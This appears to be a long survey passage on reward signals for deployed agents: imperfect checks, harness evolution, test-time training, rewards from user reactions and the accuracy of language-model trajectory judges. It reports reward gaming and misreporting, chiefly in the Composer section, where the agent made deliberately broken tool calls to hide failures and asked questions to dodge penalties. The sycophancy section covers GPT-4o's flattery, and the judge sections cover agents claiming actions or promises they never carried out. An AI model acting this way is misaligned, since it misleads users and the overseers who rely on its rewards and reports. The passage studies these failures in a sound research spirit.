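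They also work out when acting on an imperfect check does more good than harm. Suppose an engineer adds a repair step to the harness that runs only when the check flags an outcome and leaves everything else alone. The success rate then changes by

Δ = m·[π·r − (1 − π)·u]

where m is the share of outcomes that the check flags, π is the share of those that are truly wrong, r is the chance that the repair fixes a wrong outcome, and u is the chance that it spoils a correct one. Say the check flags 20% of the refund agent's runs, and the repair fixes 60% of the wrong ones it touches and spoils 40% of the correct ones. If three quarters of the flagged runs are wrong, the success rate rises by 7 points. If only 30% are wrong, it falls by 2 points, even though the repair itself hasn't changed.

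If a check is sound for rejection, π is 1 and the repair can't lower the success rate. But the operator still can't tell whether the repair helped, because when a warning disappears, the outcome may be correct or may be wrong in a way the check doesn't cover. An agent rewarded for avoiding error messages could get a perfect score without handling any more refunds correctly.

Tests that the agent writes for itself are the weakest of these signals, because the agent can misunderstand the task in the same way in both the work and the test. One precaution is to run the test both before and after the work. A coding harness produced by Nie and colleagues' system instructs the agent to write a script that reproduces the reported bug, run it to see the wrong behaviour, and only then edit the code and rerun the script. A script that fails before the edit and passes afterwards has detected a change,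 but whether it tests the right behaviour still depends on the agent having understood the bug report.

### Choosing a better harness from its traces

Test-Time Harness Evolution (TTHE), the system of Nie and colleagues, uses execution signals to choose between versions of the agent's program instead of scoring single runs. One frozen model, DeepSeek V4 Flash in the main experiments, does the tasks, writes the revisions and judges them. Only the program around the model differs from role to role. In the reference setup, the system works through the tasks in batches of ten:

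1. The current harness attempts all ten tasks, while the system records the model's outputs, tool responses, errors and results.
2. Three proposers, which are coding agents, each revise their own copy of the harness. One makes conservative repairs, one explores, and one has an adversarial role. Each can read the code and traces of all three copies.
3. The system runs the revised harnesses on the same ten tasks. If a revision doesn't load, its parent stays in place.
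4. The proposers revise their own latest versions, for three rounds in total.
5. A judge reads the code and traces of the three final harnesses, runs further probes if it needs them, and picks one.

The judge also receives the partial checks mentioned earlier, including the share of public tests passed and whether the output has the right shape, such as a single number for a counting question. A query can run without errors and still answer the wrong question, so the selection depends on a language model's assessment of the evidence, not on execution signals alone.

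| Benchmark | Work | Tasks | Fixed harness | TTHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Database queries | 50 | 12.7% | 48.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 60 | 29.4% | 37.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bugs in real code repositories | 40 | 21.7% | 34.2% |
| DS-1000 | Data-science code | 50 | 34.7% | 42.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 89 | 55.1% | 67.8% |
| claw-eval | Office work across several services | 30 | 48.9% | 69.4% |

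The figures are averages over three runs, and TTHE scored higher in every run. The claw-eval row gives an average graded score, not a success rate. Most of the test sets are small, and on DS-1000 the gain amounts to four tasks. Task selection also favoured the two largest gains. Nie and colleagues took the BIRD questions from those the fixed harness had repeatedly missed, and the claw-eval tasks from those on which it scored below 0.60. These two rows measure how far a weak program can recover on tasks it was failing, rather than general improvement. On Terminal-Bench, where they report no such screening, the gain was 12.7 points.

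The claw-eval tasks are the closest to the refund agent's work. On them, the system added rules telling the agent to cite the ID of every record it retrieved, to link services by exact email address or ID instead of display name, and to report only actions it had carried out through a tool. A service agent would benefit from all of these rules, but none would stop it from confusing two date fields.

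Extra attempts alone don't explain TTHE's gains. In a single reference run on BIRD, the fixed harness scored 12%. It scored 16% when it made ten attempts per question and chose the answer by a vote over the query results, while TTHE scored 50%.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement lasts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) proposes a comparison called harness scaling, in which the model revises the harness for one task only, so any gain comes from extra computation on that task and not from a reusable design. Nie and colleagues ran a similar test by resetting the harness before each batch. The agent still scored 44%, so carrying the harness forward added only six points, or three questions. A transfer experiment gives better evidence that the harnesses are reusable. With a harness evolved on three databases and then frozen, the agent answered 10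 of 20 questions about four other databases, compared with 2 using the original harness.

The judge didn't always choose the best harness available. Nie and colleagues don't say how often this happened, but they do measure how many correct answers were lost. In the BIRD reference run, the chosen harnesses answered 25 of the 50 questions correctly. Picking the best of the three final candidates for every batch would have given 32, and allowing candidates from earlier rounds would have given 35. The fixed harness had answered 6, so the judge's choices gained 19 of the 26 extra correct answers available from the final candidates. In one batch, the judge chose a harness that solved three of the ten tasks over one that solved four. Some of the queries it accepted ran without errors but returned extra columns or the wrong level of detail.

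A longer search doesn't reliably help either. With a single branch, accuracy was 46% after one round of revisions and 40% after three. The judge has nothing to choose between when there is only one branch, so the later revisions seem to have made the program worse. But each figure comes from one run on 50 questions, so the difference is three questions.

### When the environment keeps score

Some environments return a running score, so the agent doesn't have to infer success from error messages. *EvoTest* (He, Liu et al., 2025) introduces Jericho Test-Time Learning (J-TTL), a benchmark built from six text adventure games. The agent types commands such as "unlock door with key", and the game returns a description and any points earned. The agent plays the same game several times in a row, each time from the same starting state and for up to 110 steps. Its result is the total points earned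 over all attempts, divided by the maximum possible.

Their agent, also called EvoTest, changes everything except the model's weights. After each game, a second model reads the transcript and proposes new configurations, which may include a rewritten prompt, different sampling settings or new code for summarizing progress. It also stores the actions that immediately preceded a score increase. For the next game, the system picks the configuration with the highest value of

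μ + β·√(log N / (1 + n))

where μ is the configuration's average game score so far, n is how often the system has tried it, N is the total number of trials, and β sets how much to favour new configurations. If a new version does badly, its average falls and the system can return to the old one. When He and colleagues replaced this rule with a greedy choice, the result on the game *Detective* dropped from 0.94 to 0.68, because one lucky game could put a poor configuration in charge. Even an exact score is weak evidence when it comes from a single attempt.

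With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the player, EvoTest averaged 0.47 over the six games, compared with 0.34 for the best competing method and 0.11 without learning. Most of that lead comes from *Detective* and *Library*. On the other four games, EvoTest averaged 0.28 and Reflexion, a simpler method that adds written reflections on past failures to the prompt, averaged 0.23. GRPO training after each game averaged 0.30, but with a different model. Each GRPO update took five to ten minutes on four high-end GPUs, while an EvoTest update took 20 to 30 seconds.

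EvoTest also relied on an outside model, OpenAI's o3, to propose the changes. When the much smaller Qwen3-8B proposed them instead, the *Detective* result fell to 0.68. Part of the gain wouldn't count under the strict definition of test-time adaptation, which rules out a stronger teacher.

An agent can learn the wrong behavior even from an accurate score. Suppose an agent earns ten points in every game by opening the first door and never gets any further. If every scoring action receives full credit, opening the door is still rated highly each time, so the agent keeps repeating it. EARN, from Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026) in *Actions Should Earn Their Credit*, reduces the credit for progress the agent has already made.

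EARN maintains a *progress frontier*, based on scores that the agent has reached more than once in recent attempts. When the score goes up, the method takes the segment of L actions leading to the increase and gives action number i the credit

cᵢ = (1 − i/L)·ℓ + (i/L)·h

For a score at or below the frontier, ℓ is 0 and h is a small number α. For a score above it, ℓ is a positive offset ρ and h is 1. With four actions, α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, the credits for repeating old progress rise from 0.075 to 0.3, while those for new progress rise from 0.4 to 1. EARN combines these credits with a second set computed for every step of every attempt, and uses the result to adjust the probabilities of the model's proposed actions without changing its weights. In the last four attempts, the agent replays its best stored sequence of actions as long as the situation matches the recording.

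Sun and colleagues tested EARN on text adventures, simulated science experiments and the survival game Crafter. EARN had the best or joint-best average over the final four attempts in 31 of 33 settings. On the text adventure ZTUU, with 30 attempts of 30 steps each, it averaged 20.8 points, against 6.3 for JitRL, the next-best method.

That measure suits a method that replays its best run in exactly those four attempts. Without replay, EARN's ZTUU average falls to 12.0, still almost twice JitRL's. Removing only the frontier-based segment credits also lowers it to 12.0, so both parts contribute. The step-by-step credits are less clearly useful, since removing them lowered the ZTUU average but raised the Zork III average from 4.0 to 5.0.

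All of this is much easier in the game than in unlabelled office or web work, because the game provides an immediate, correct score and can restart from the beginning. A refund desk has no such score and cannot be restarted. EARN also assumes that a higher score is still possible, so repeating an earlier result deserves less credit. At a refund desk, though, the goal is to handle the hundredth request as correctly as the first.

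### Learning from the environment's text without a reward

An agent can also train on the text of its own run without scoring it. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, agentic test-time training (aTTT). Every five steps, aTTT updates a small set of added weights by *next-token prediction*, the objective used to pretrain language models. The training text is either the agent's latest reasoning and action, the latest observation from the environment, or a short note the model writes on its progress so far.

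Next-token prediction makes everything in the training text more probable, whether or not it helped the agent, so in effect every token gets the same positive reward. This is harmless, and possibly useful, while the agent keeps discovering things, because the updates help it retain information that would otherwise be buried in a long context. It becomes a problem when the agent is stuck. If the refund agent keeps searching for a mistyped order number, the training text fills up with failed searches. Each update makes the agent more likely to search again, which adds another failed search to the training text.

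The remedy is to give repeated text less weight. For each token, the method finds the three-token sequences that contain it, counts how often each appeared in earlier updates, and takes the highest count, f. The token's weight in the training loss is

w = max(0.05, 1/(1 + f))

A new phrase gets the full weight of 1, and a phrase that has appeared four times before gets 0.2. If the agent tries a different order number inside an otherwise familiar sentence, the number still gets full weight. A simpler filter that skips repetitive updates would lose the new number.

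The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and on 150 software bugs from SWE-bench Lite. The training text is the agent's own output for ALFWorld and the progress note for SWE-bench Lite.

| Benchmark and model | No training | Unweighted training | aTTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-4B | 1.9% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-3-12B | 22.4% | 22.1% | 24.3% |
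| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 50.7% | 53.1% | 55.7% |
| SWE-bench Lite, Qwen3.5-9B | 35.6% | – | 38.4% |
| SWE-bench Lite, Qwen3.5-27B | 57.8% | – | 62.7% |

The gains from aTTT are modest, and its advantage over unweighted training is often within the margin of error, but it beat unweighted training in all nine ALFWorld combinations of model and text source. Unweighted training barely lowered success rates even at worst, so the evidence that it reinforces a stuck agent comes mostly from the model's weights. In failed runs, it moved the weights several times further from the original model than aTTT did. Repetition in the training text also rose early in failed runs and stayed high, so an operator can use it as a warning sign without labels.

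Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude that the method mainly preserves skills the model already has. It barely helped the 4B model, which rarely solved tasks even before training, or the 27B model on ALFWorld, where it was already fairly stable. Qwen3.5-9B scored 54.3% on ALFWorld when trained on the progress notes. With the same notes in the prompt instead, it scored 49.3%, slightly worse than with neither.

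Repetition is only a proxy for being stuck. An agent that makes a *new* mistake at every step would train on all of them at full weight, including a confident misreading of a delivery date the first time it occurs. aTTT also discards the added weights after each task, so the refund agent would start the next conversation with nothing learned from this one. This makes aTTT more useful for keeping a long run on track than for learning across tasks.

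### Users' reactions as a reward

Even when users aren't asked to grade an agent's work, they react to it by accepting it, correcting it, repeating the request or giving up. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published the clearest public account of training on such reactions. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab makes one prediction at a time, so it is not an agent in the sense used here, but its reward is easy to follow.

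Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Changing the rewards for accepted and rejected suggestions changes this threshold, and therefore how often the model may interrupt the user. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, for example, would raise the threshold to 50%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also takes the size of the suggestion into account.

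Cursor's users see only one suggestion at a time, so there is no group of rollouts to compare. Cursor instead uses a basic policy-gradient method, which makes each suggestion more or less probable in proportion to its own reward. The calculation works only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor must release each new version to users before the next training step. One cycle took one and a half to two hours.

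The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement is that they saw fewer unwanted ones.

Developers also have to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system built on an open coding assistant. The system records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer spends those ten seconds answering a colleague, the training still treats the suggestion as rejected.

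Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the training cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, and tests the new version on its evaluation suites before release. They don't give the reward values. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These changes are small, and the company trains on the same kinds of user reactions, so they are not independent evidence that the code was better.

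Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding runs with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. A refund agent could do the same by asking the customer for one more document whenever a case looked difficult.

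In conversation, users usually react with a sentence rather than a keystroke. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains personal agents on repeated requests, corrections and explicit feedback. It extracts evaluative signals about how well an action worked and directive signals about what to change from whatever follows the action. "No, I meant the other order" contains both. Unlike counting Tab presses, interpreting that sentence requires a language model, so part of the reward again depends on a model's interpretation.

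Silence is harder to use, because a customer who stops replying to the refund agent may have what she needs or may have given up. A second message about the same kettle a week later is better evidence that something went wrong, but by then the agent has handled many other cases. Low volume is another obstacle. Jackson and colleagues call their training signal noisy and say they need large batches to see progress. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and few customer-service desks could come close to that.

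### Approval is not success

The main objection to all of these signals is that people can approve of a bad result. Suppose customers who request a refund too late react well 95% of the time if the agent pays them anyway, and 40% of the time if it correctly passes the case to a colleague. A reward based on their reactions then favours breaking the policy. More data only makes the agent more certain to learn the wrong behaviour, as with a biased majority vote. The customers are reacting honestly, but they have no reason to know or care what the shop's policy requires.

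The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 within days of releasing it. OpenAI withdrew the update because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new model, so the trial did not prevent the release. GPT-4o did not learn continuously in deployment, but a system that did would face the same pressure towards sycophancy with every update.

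Jackson and colleagues offer a partial reply. A model that cheats on a benchmark gets a higher score, whereas users with real work to do notice when something is wrong, so each attempt to cheat becomes a kind of bug report. They argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better. Their argument depends largely on that condition, and their own second example weakens it. The agent asked too many clarifying questions, and users' reactions didn't correct this. The company noticed through monitoring that the agent was editing less and then changed the reward.

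Another reply is to wait for consequences instead of collecting first impressions. An edit that is still in the code some time later is more likely to be good than one the programmer has only just accepted, because bad code tends to cause trouble for the people who keep it. Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, since users will be judging a finished result.

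This works for programmers because they usually have to deal with the agent's mistakes themselves. In the refund case, the shop loses money and the customer gains from the mistake, so she won't complain later. The shop would need a separate check, such as a rule that gives zero reward to any unreviewed refund made more than thirty days after delivery, whatever the customer thought of it. Her reaction could then help choose among the runs that pass, based on things she can judge, such as whether the reply was clear.

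## How well does a language model grade a whole trajectory?

A fixed rule about late refunds catches only one kind of mistake. To catch mistakes that no rule covers, developers often use a language model as a trajectory judge. A judge can grade almost any task in deployment without labels, but nobody checks its verdicts there. Researchers therefore test judges beforehand on runs whose outcomes they already know.

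### From a record to a reward

The designer of a judge chooses what the model reads, which question it answers, and how a program turns the answer into a number. What the model reads limits which mistakes the judge can find.

| What the judge reads | What this shows about the late kettle refund |
|---|---|
| The request and the final reply | The customer asked for a refund and got a polite confirmation |
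| The last screen | The refund went through |
| A sample of screens, with the agent's actions | The agent opened the order page first, but the dates are legible only if that screen is in the sample |
| Every action and its result | The order record, with the delivery date and the "last updated" date |
| The agent's stated reasoning as well | The agent took the "last updated" date for the delivery date |

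*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests six judge designs on agents that operate phone apps. Five come from earlier benchmarks, including two from A3. One A3 judge reads the last screenshot and a text list of the elements on it, and the other splits the task into sub-goals and looks for evidence of each. The SPA-Bench judge reads every screenshot, with a red dot wherever the agent tapped. The AndroidArena judge works mainly from text, and the AgentRewardBench judge reads the last screen and a summary of the steps. The sixth design, a simple baseline, lists the agent's actions in order with up to 48 screenshots, sampled evenly if the run has more.

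The baseline's prompt instructs the model to judge the outcome rather than the path, to count a success even if it came before the last step, and to forgive mistakes the agent corrected. At a refund desk, judging only the outcome would mean ignoring a skipped identity check. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, gives one of the judges for a simulated refund desk the opposite instruction: "a right answer reached the wrong way is still a failure".

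The baseline returns a 1 or a 0, a confidence level and a short reason, and a training program can use the 1 or 0 directly as the reward. The AgentRewardBench judge returns four answers, on success, side effects, efficiency and repetition, but only the answer on success counts here.

Even the final step of converting a judge's output into a recorded verdict can go wrong. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, describe a judge that correctly concluded that the agent had never created the required file, yet the recorded verdict was a pass. They suspect that the judge ran out of tokens or that the program read the wrong part of its output. A fixed answer format makes such errors less likely. Mohammadi uses one that puts the reasoning before the verdict, and all 2,000 verdicts in the main experiment were readable.

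### How often the verdict is right

AgentRewardBench, published by Lù and colleagues in 2025, was an early large test of such judges. Experts labelled 1,302 runs of web agents, and 12 judges graded the same runs. According to Wang, Gu and colleagues, its main measure was precision, the share of accepted runs that succeeded, because developers want to train agents on the runs a judge accepts.

Wang, Gu and colleagues also built MobileJudgeBench, a similar benchmark for phones. It contains 931 runs by four agents across 68 apps. Two to four people labelled each run, and any two of them agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. Combining the six judge designs with five language models produced 30 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. A judge that accepted every run would score 53%, the share of runs that succeeded.

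Accuracy hides which mistakes a judge makes. The last two columns below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Judge design and model | Accuracy | Failed runs it accepts | Successful runs it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 15% | 4% |
| SPA-Bench, GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 15% | 4% |
| AgentRewardBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.2% | 13% | 13% |
| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1% | 40% | 2% |
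| A3 with sub-goals, GPT-5-mini | 78.1% | 6% | 36% |

The bottom two judges have nearly the same accuracy but make opposite errors. If used to provide rewards, the Qwen judge would reinforce many failures, while the A3 judge would penalize more than a third of the successes.

When an agent usually fails, even the best judge's acceptances become less reliable. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20 of 100 hard tasks and the top judge keeps the error rates in the table. It accepts 19 of the successes and about 12 of the 80 failures, so nearly 40% of the runs it accepts are failures. A team that chooses a judge for its 91% accuracy on a balanced test set could easily overlook this.

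A judge that grades individual runs poorly can still rank agents well. Wang, Gu and colleagues ranked 24 combinations of agent and benchmark by success rate, once with human labels and once with each judge. The ranking from the Qwen judge that accepts 40% of failures had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order. Errors that affect all agents about equally don't change the ranking. They matter more in training, where the reward has to separate good and bad attempts by a single agent.

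More elaborate designs didn't reliably improve on the simple baseline, which was the most accurate design with three of the five models and came within 1.2 points of the best with the other two. Switching models within the same design changed accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 points. The legibility of screenshots mattered more than their number. At about equal cost, GPT-5-mini reached 91.2% accuracy with 16 larger screenshots and 86.6% with 192 tiny ones. In a separate test with only three screenshots, adding the agent's stated reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.7 points and left Qwen's unchanged.

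All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may well judge more accurately. But some of the errors came from missing evidence, which a better model can't supply.

### Seven causes of error

To find out why judges fail, Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at runs that at least four of the five older designs misjudged when using the same model. GPT-5-mini had 48 such runs (30 false rejections and 18 false acceptances), and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had 78 (7 false rejections and 71 false acceptances).

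| Cause | GPT | Qwen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False rejections* | | | |
| Fixating on the last screen | 12 | 1 | The agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen |
| Unfamiliar form of success | 9 | 4 | "Start chatting" required only an open conversation, but the judges wanted a sent message |
| Invisible change | 7 | 1 | The agent added songs to a queue but never opened the queue |
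| No visual confirmation | 2 | 1 | No screenshot shows that the agent made the profile private |
| *False acceptances* | | | |
| Ignored constraint | 5 | 27 | The agent opened a parking lot, but not the nearest one |
| Partial completion | 5 | 27 | The agent typed a note but never saved it |
| Superficial match | 8 | 17 | The right flight results appeared, but the agent never identified the cheapest flight |

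Several of these causes would also affect the refund agent's judge. A judge that focuses too much on the final reply will miss a correct escalation earlier in the conversation. One that ignores constraints will register a completed refund without checking the thirty-day limit.

The causes need different fixes. A judge can catch an ignored constraint by rereading the request, and it can avoid relying too much on the last screen if it sees earlier ones. But a saved note and an unsaved one may look the same in a screenshot, so the judge would have to check for the file. The "unfamiliar form of success" cases are partly disagreements about what the task meant, and many people would agree with the judges about the unsent message.

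The Qwen judges had a strong tendency to accept whatever looked finished, with ten false acceptances for every false rejection. This tendency depends on the model, since the GPT judges mostly made false rejections. Only 22 hard cases are common to both models, and 17 of those are false acceptances. Requiring both models to accept a run would probably prevent many of Qwen's 71 false acceptances, but would add GPT's false rejections. Asking the same model through several different prompts would help much less, because nearly every prompt got these cases wrong.

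### A flag is not always a detection

A judge can reject a failed run for a reason unrelated to the failure. For example, a judge biased against short replies will reject some failed runs just because their replies are short. Mohammadi designed an experiment to distinguish such rejections from those where the judge detected the failure, using a simulated refund desk much like the kettle shop's.

The procedure at this desk is to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check eligibility, then either refund the exact amount authorised or escalate, and reply. A fixed script handles every case correctly and so produces clean runs. A second program makes one change to a clean run, such as deleting the eligibility check, and replays it so that the tools return real results. Every faulty run therefore has a clean *parent*, and nobody has to label the runs. The test set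 contains 100 clean runs and 50 runs for each of six faults.

Like a real payment tool, the one here issues a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility, so a run can break the procedure and still end with the right refund. For four of the six faults, the final reply is identical to the parent's.

Qwen2.5-14B graded the runs in two ways. As a reply-only judge, it read the request and the final reply, and was told not to treat unseen steps as evidence of failure. As a step judge, it read the entire record and had to check each step against the procedure. To *flag* a run means to reject it, so a flag on a clean run is a false rejection.

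*Paired discrimination* compares how often a judge flags faulty runs with how often it flags the same runs without the fault:

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean parents flagged)

Δ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are unrelated to the fault. The table shows Δ and *recall*, which here means the share of faulty runs that the judge flags. Wang, Gu and colleagues use recall for successes instead. Δ uses 251 of the 300 faulty runs because some parents were missing from the test set.

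| Fault | Reply-only judge: recall | Δ | Step judge: recall | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
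| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The reply-only judge can't have detected the refunds made without an eligibility check, because its input was exactly the same with and without the fault. It still flagged about three quarters of them. On the first fault in the table, it flagged 17 of the 50 faulty runs and 17 of their 50 parents.

The judge's flags depended on the type of case. It flagged 13 of 17 *correct* full-price refunds but none of the 50 correct escalations for expired, non-refundable or mismatched orders. An agent can skip the check before a refund only when it gives a refund, and this judge tends to flag refunds anyway, so skipped checks looked easy to detect.

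Suppose such a judge supplied the rewards for GRPO, and one rollout in a group skipped the eligibility check. If all the replies were the same, the judge would give every rollout the same reward and the model would learn nothing from the group. Real replies vary in wording, so the rewards might vary too, and the model would then learn to use whichever wording the judge scored highest.

A judge can get high recall by flagging nearly every run. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs when told to check each step, catching 99% of the faults but also flagging all 100 clean runs. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.85, well above the reply-only judge's 0.71, but its Δ was about zero. Flagging every run gives a high F1 on this test because three quarters of the runs were faulty.

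Recall can also change for reasons unrelated to the judge's ability. Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test with the same model and prompt but a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on the first four faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while Δ stayed at zero.

Grouping the faults by severity doesn't solve the problem either. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that spoiled the outcome, such as a wrong refund, and 45% of those that didn't. Subtracting the flag rates on their clean parents leaves 39 and 5 points. All 39 points come from runs that stopped early, where the reply itself had changed.

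### What the step judge catches and misses

The step judge did far better with the same model. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. But with only 100 clean runs tested, the true rate of false rejections could be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of the shop's runs were faulty, a rate that high would make almost half of the judge's flags wrong.

The judge often missed invented promises, where the agent follows the procedure but then adds a false sentence to its reply. In one run, the agent tells the customer that it has cancelled a subscription, although the record mentions no subscription and the agent cancelled nothing. The judge checked all six steps, found each one correct and accepted the run with a confidence of 0.92. It caught a made-up apology voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three promises only once in 42 runs. Giving a judge the full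 record doesn't ensure that it compares the reply with that record. A separate check of each claim in the reply might help, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

The two judges differed in both what they read and what they were told to do, so Mohammadi also tested the remaining combinations. A judge that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply reached a Δ of 0.69 on the faults that left the reply unchanged, compared with 1.00 when told to check each step. Under the reply-only instruction, it flagged every unauthorised refund, 32 of 50 requests for an invented product code and only 6 of 50 repeated lookups. A judge told to check each step but shown only the reply got a Δ of about zero. The judge therefore needed to see the steps to detect these faults, and the instruction to check each step helped it detect the less obvious ones.

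Taking a majority vote over three samples from the step judge didn't measurably improve its grading, and it took about 30 seconds per run instead of 10. On 32 of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed, all three samples had accepted the run. Extra votes don't correct an error that the judge makes consistently, which is also a limitation of majority-vote rewards.

A program with eight fixed rules caught four of the six faults every time and rejected no clean run. It missed the repeated lookup and the invented promise, which none of its rules covered. Mohammadi then tried a ninth rule that required the script's exact order of steps. It caught every repeated lookup but also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the original rules had passed. Many of those runs had skipped the eligibility check before escalating or had escalated twice, so some of the flags were arguably deserved. A strict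 rule about step order suits a script better than an agent that may take another acceptable route.

The faults in the main experiment are artificial, and each breaks a single step of an otherwise perfect run. To test the judge on natural mistakes, Mohammadi had Qwen2.5-14B act as the agent in 60 cases. The rules and an outcome check found faults in 13 runs, all of which had stopped too soon. The step judge flagged only 6 of these, although it had flagged 44 of 50 artificial early stops in the same series of tests. In the 7 it missed, the agent looked up the order and then sent a reply that read as if it had resolved the case. The artificial early stops were easier to spot because they always ended with a message promising to get back to the customer.

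Both judge models are small and were released in 2024, and all the tests used one simulated desk. The exact percentages may not carry over to stronger models, but the zero for the reply-only judge will, because no model can detect a fault that doesn't change its input. A step judge could still struggle with the kettle mistake. At Mohammadi's desk, a tool determines eligibility, and the judge only has to check whether the agent followed the tool's result. In the kettle case, the judge would have to choose the right date from a record that already misled the agent.

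### Credit for work that never happened

Judges also accept work that an agent only claims to have done. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 42 models as agents on 233 tasks. A language model helped score 4,096 of the runs by reading a summary of each run, the files the agent left behind and a scoring guide. A program then flagged 182 positive scores as weakly supported, based on signs such as whether the agent had called a tool or written a file. A second model reviewed these and found 143 unsupported.

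| What the judge gave credit for | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated itself until it ran out of context | 86 |
| The judge mistook the reference answer in its scoring guide for the agent's answer | 26 |
| The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call but ran nothing | 20 |
| The agent's output was incomplete or malformed | 7 |
| The agent ran out of time | 4 |

One task asked which disease had killed the author of a pictured book and told the agent to save the answer to a file. The agent named the correct disease in text that resembled a file-writing command, but no file was created. The judge still awarded full marks. In another run, the agent reported no anomalies in a table that had two. The scoring guide described both anomalies, and the judge credited the agent with finding them.

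The unsupported scores make up 3.5% of all judge-scored runs, not just the failures. The true share could be higher because the second model reviewed only the suspicious scores, and it may also have made mistakes.

Most of these errors came from the weaker agents. The 12 models that Liu and colleagues ran on their own hardware, with limited context, accounted for 124 of the 143 cases, including all the endless loops and pretended tool calls. This matters for test-time training because operators can only update the weights of models they can host or otherwise train.

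Many of these grading errors are easy to prevent. If a refund agent writes "refund issued" without calling the payment tool, the execution log will have no entry for the call, and a few lines of code can check for that before a judge reads the run. Code can also detect endless repetition and missing files. Deployed agents usually have no reference answer that a judge could confuse with the agent's work, though a detailed checklist could cause the same confusion.

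### Letting the judge look for itself

A judge can also act as a grounded evaluator, which means it queries the environment itself, for example by looking for the saved note or visiting the web page the agent cited. Two systems for agents that operate graphical interfaces, ProRe (2025) and VAGEN (2026), let the judge gather evidence this way. Shi and colleagues measured how much this access helps across 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs. The tasks covered web research, files, databases and office documents.

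A program replays the agent's actions to recreate the final state of files, databases and office documents, which the judge can inspect with tools before giving its verdict. With this access, the average F1 score, which measures how well a judge identifies successful runs, rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Half of the office runs succeeded, so a judge that accepted all of them would get an F1 of about 67. Without tools, GPT-5-mini scored lower than that on slides (45), text documents (48) and spreadsheets (64). With tools, it scored between 72 and 82.

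The error rates show more clearly what access changes. The table gives them for DeepSeek-V3.2, without tools and then with them.

| Task | Failed runs it accepts | Successful runs it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 50% → 49% | 30% → 9% |
| Databases | 70% → 57% | 11% → 6% |
| Slides | 11% → 11% | 54% → 21% |
| Text documents | 39% → 28% | 25% → 17% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% → 19% | 28% → 21% |

On files and slides, the judge improved mostly by accepting successes it had previously rejected. On databases, the judge still accepted more than half of the failures, even though it could query the final data. In web research that required several linked searches, false rejections fell from 49% to 17%, but false acceptances rose from 21% to 36%. The higher F1 would therefore be misleading for a shop that wants to avoid rewarding improper refunds.

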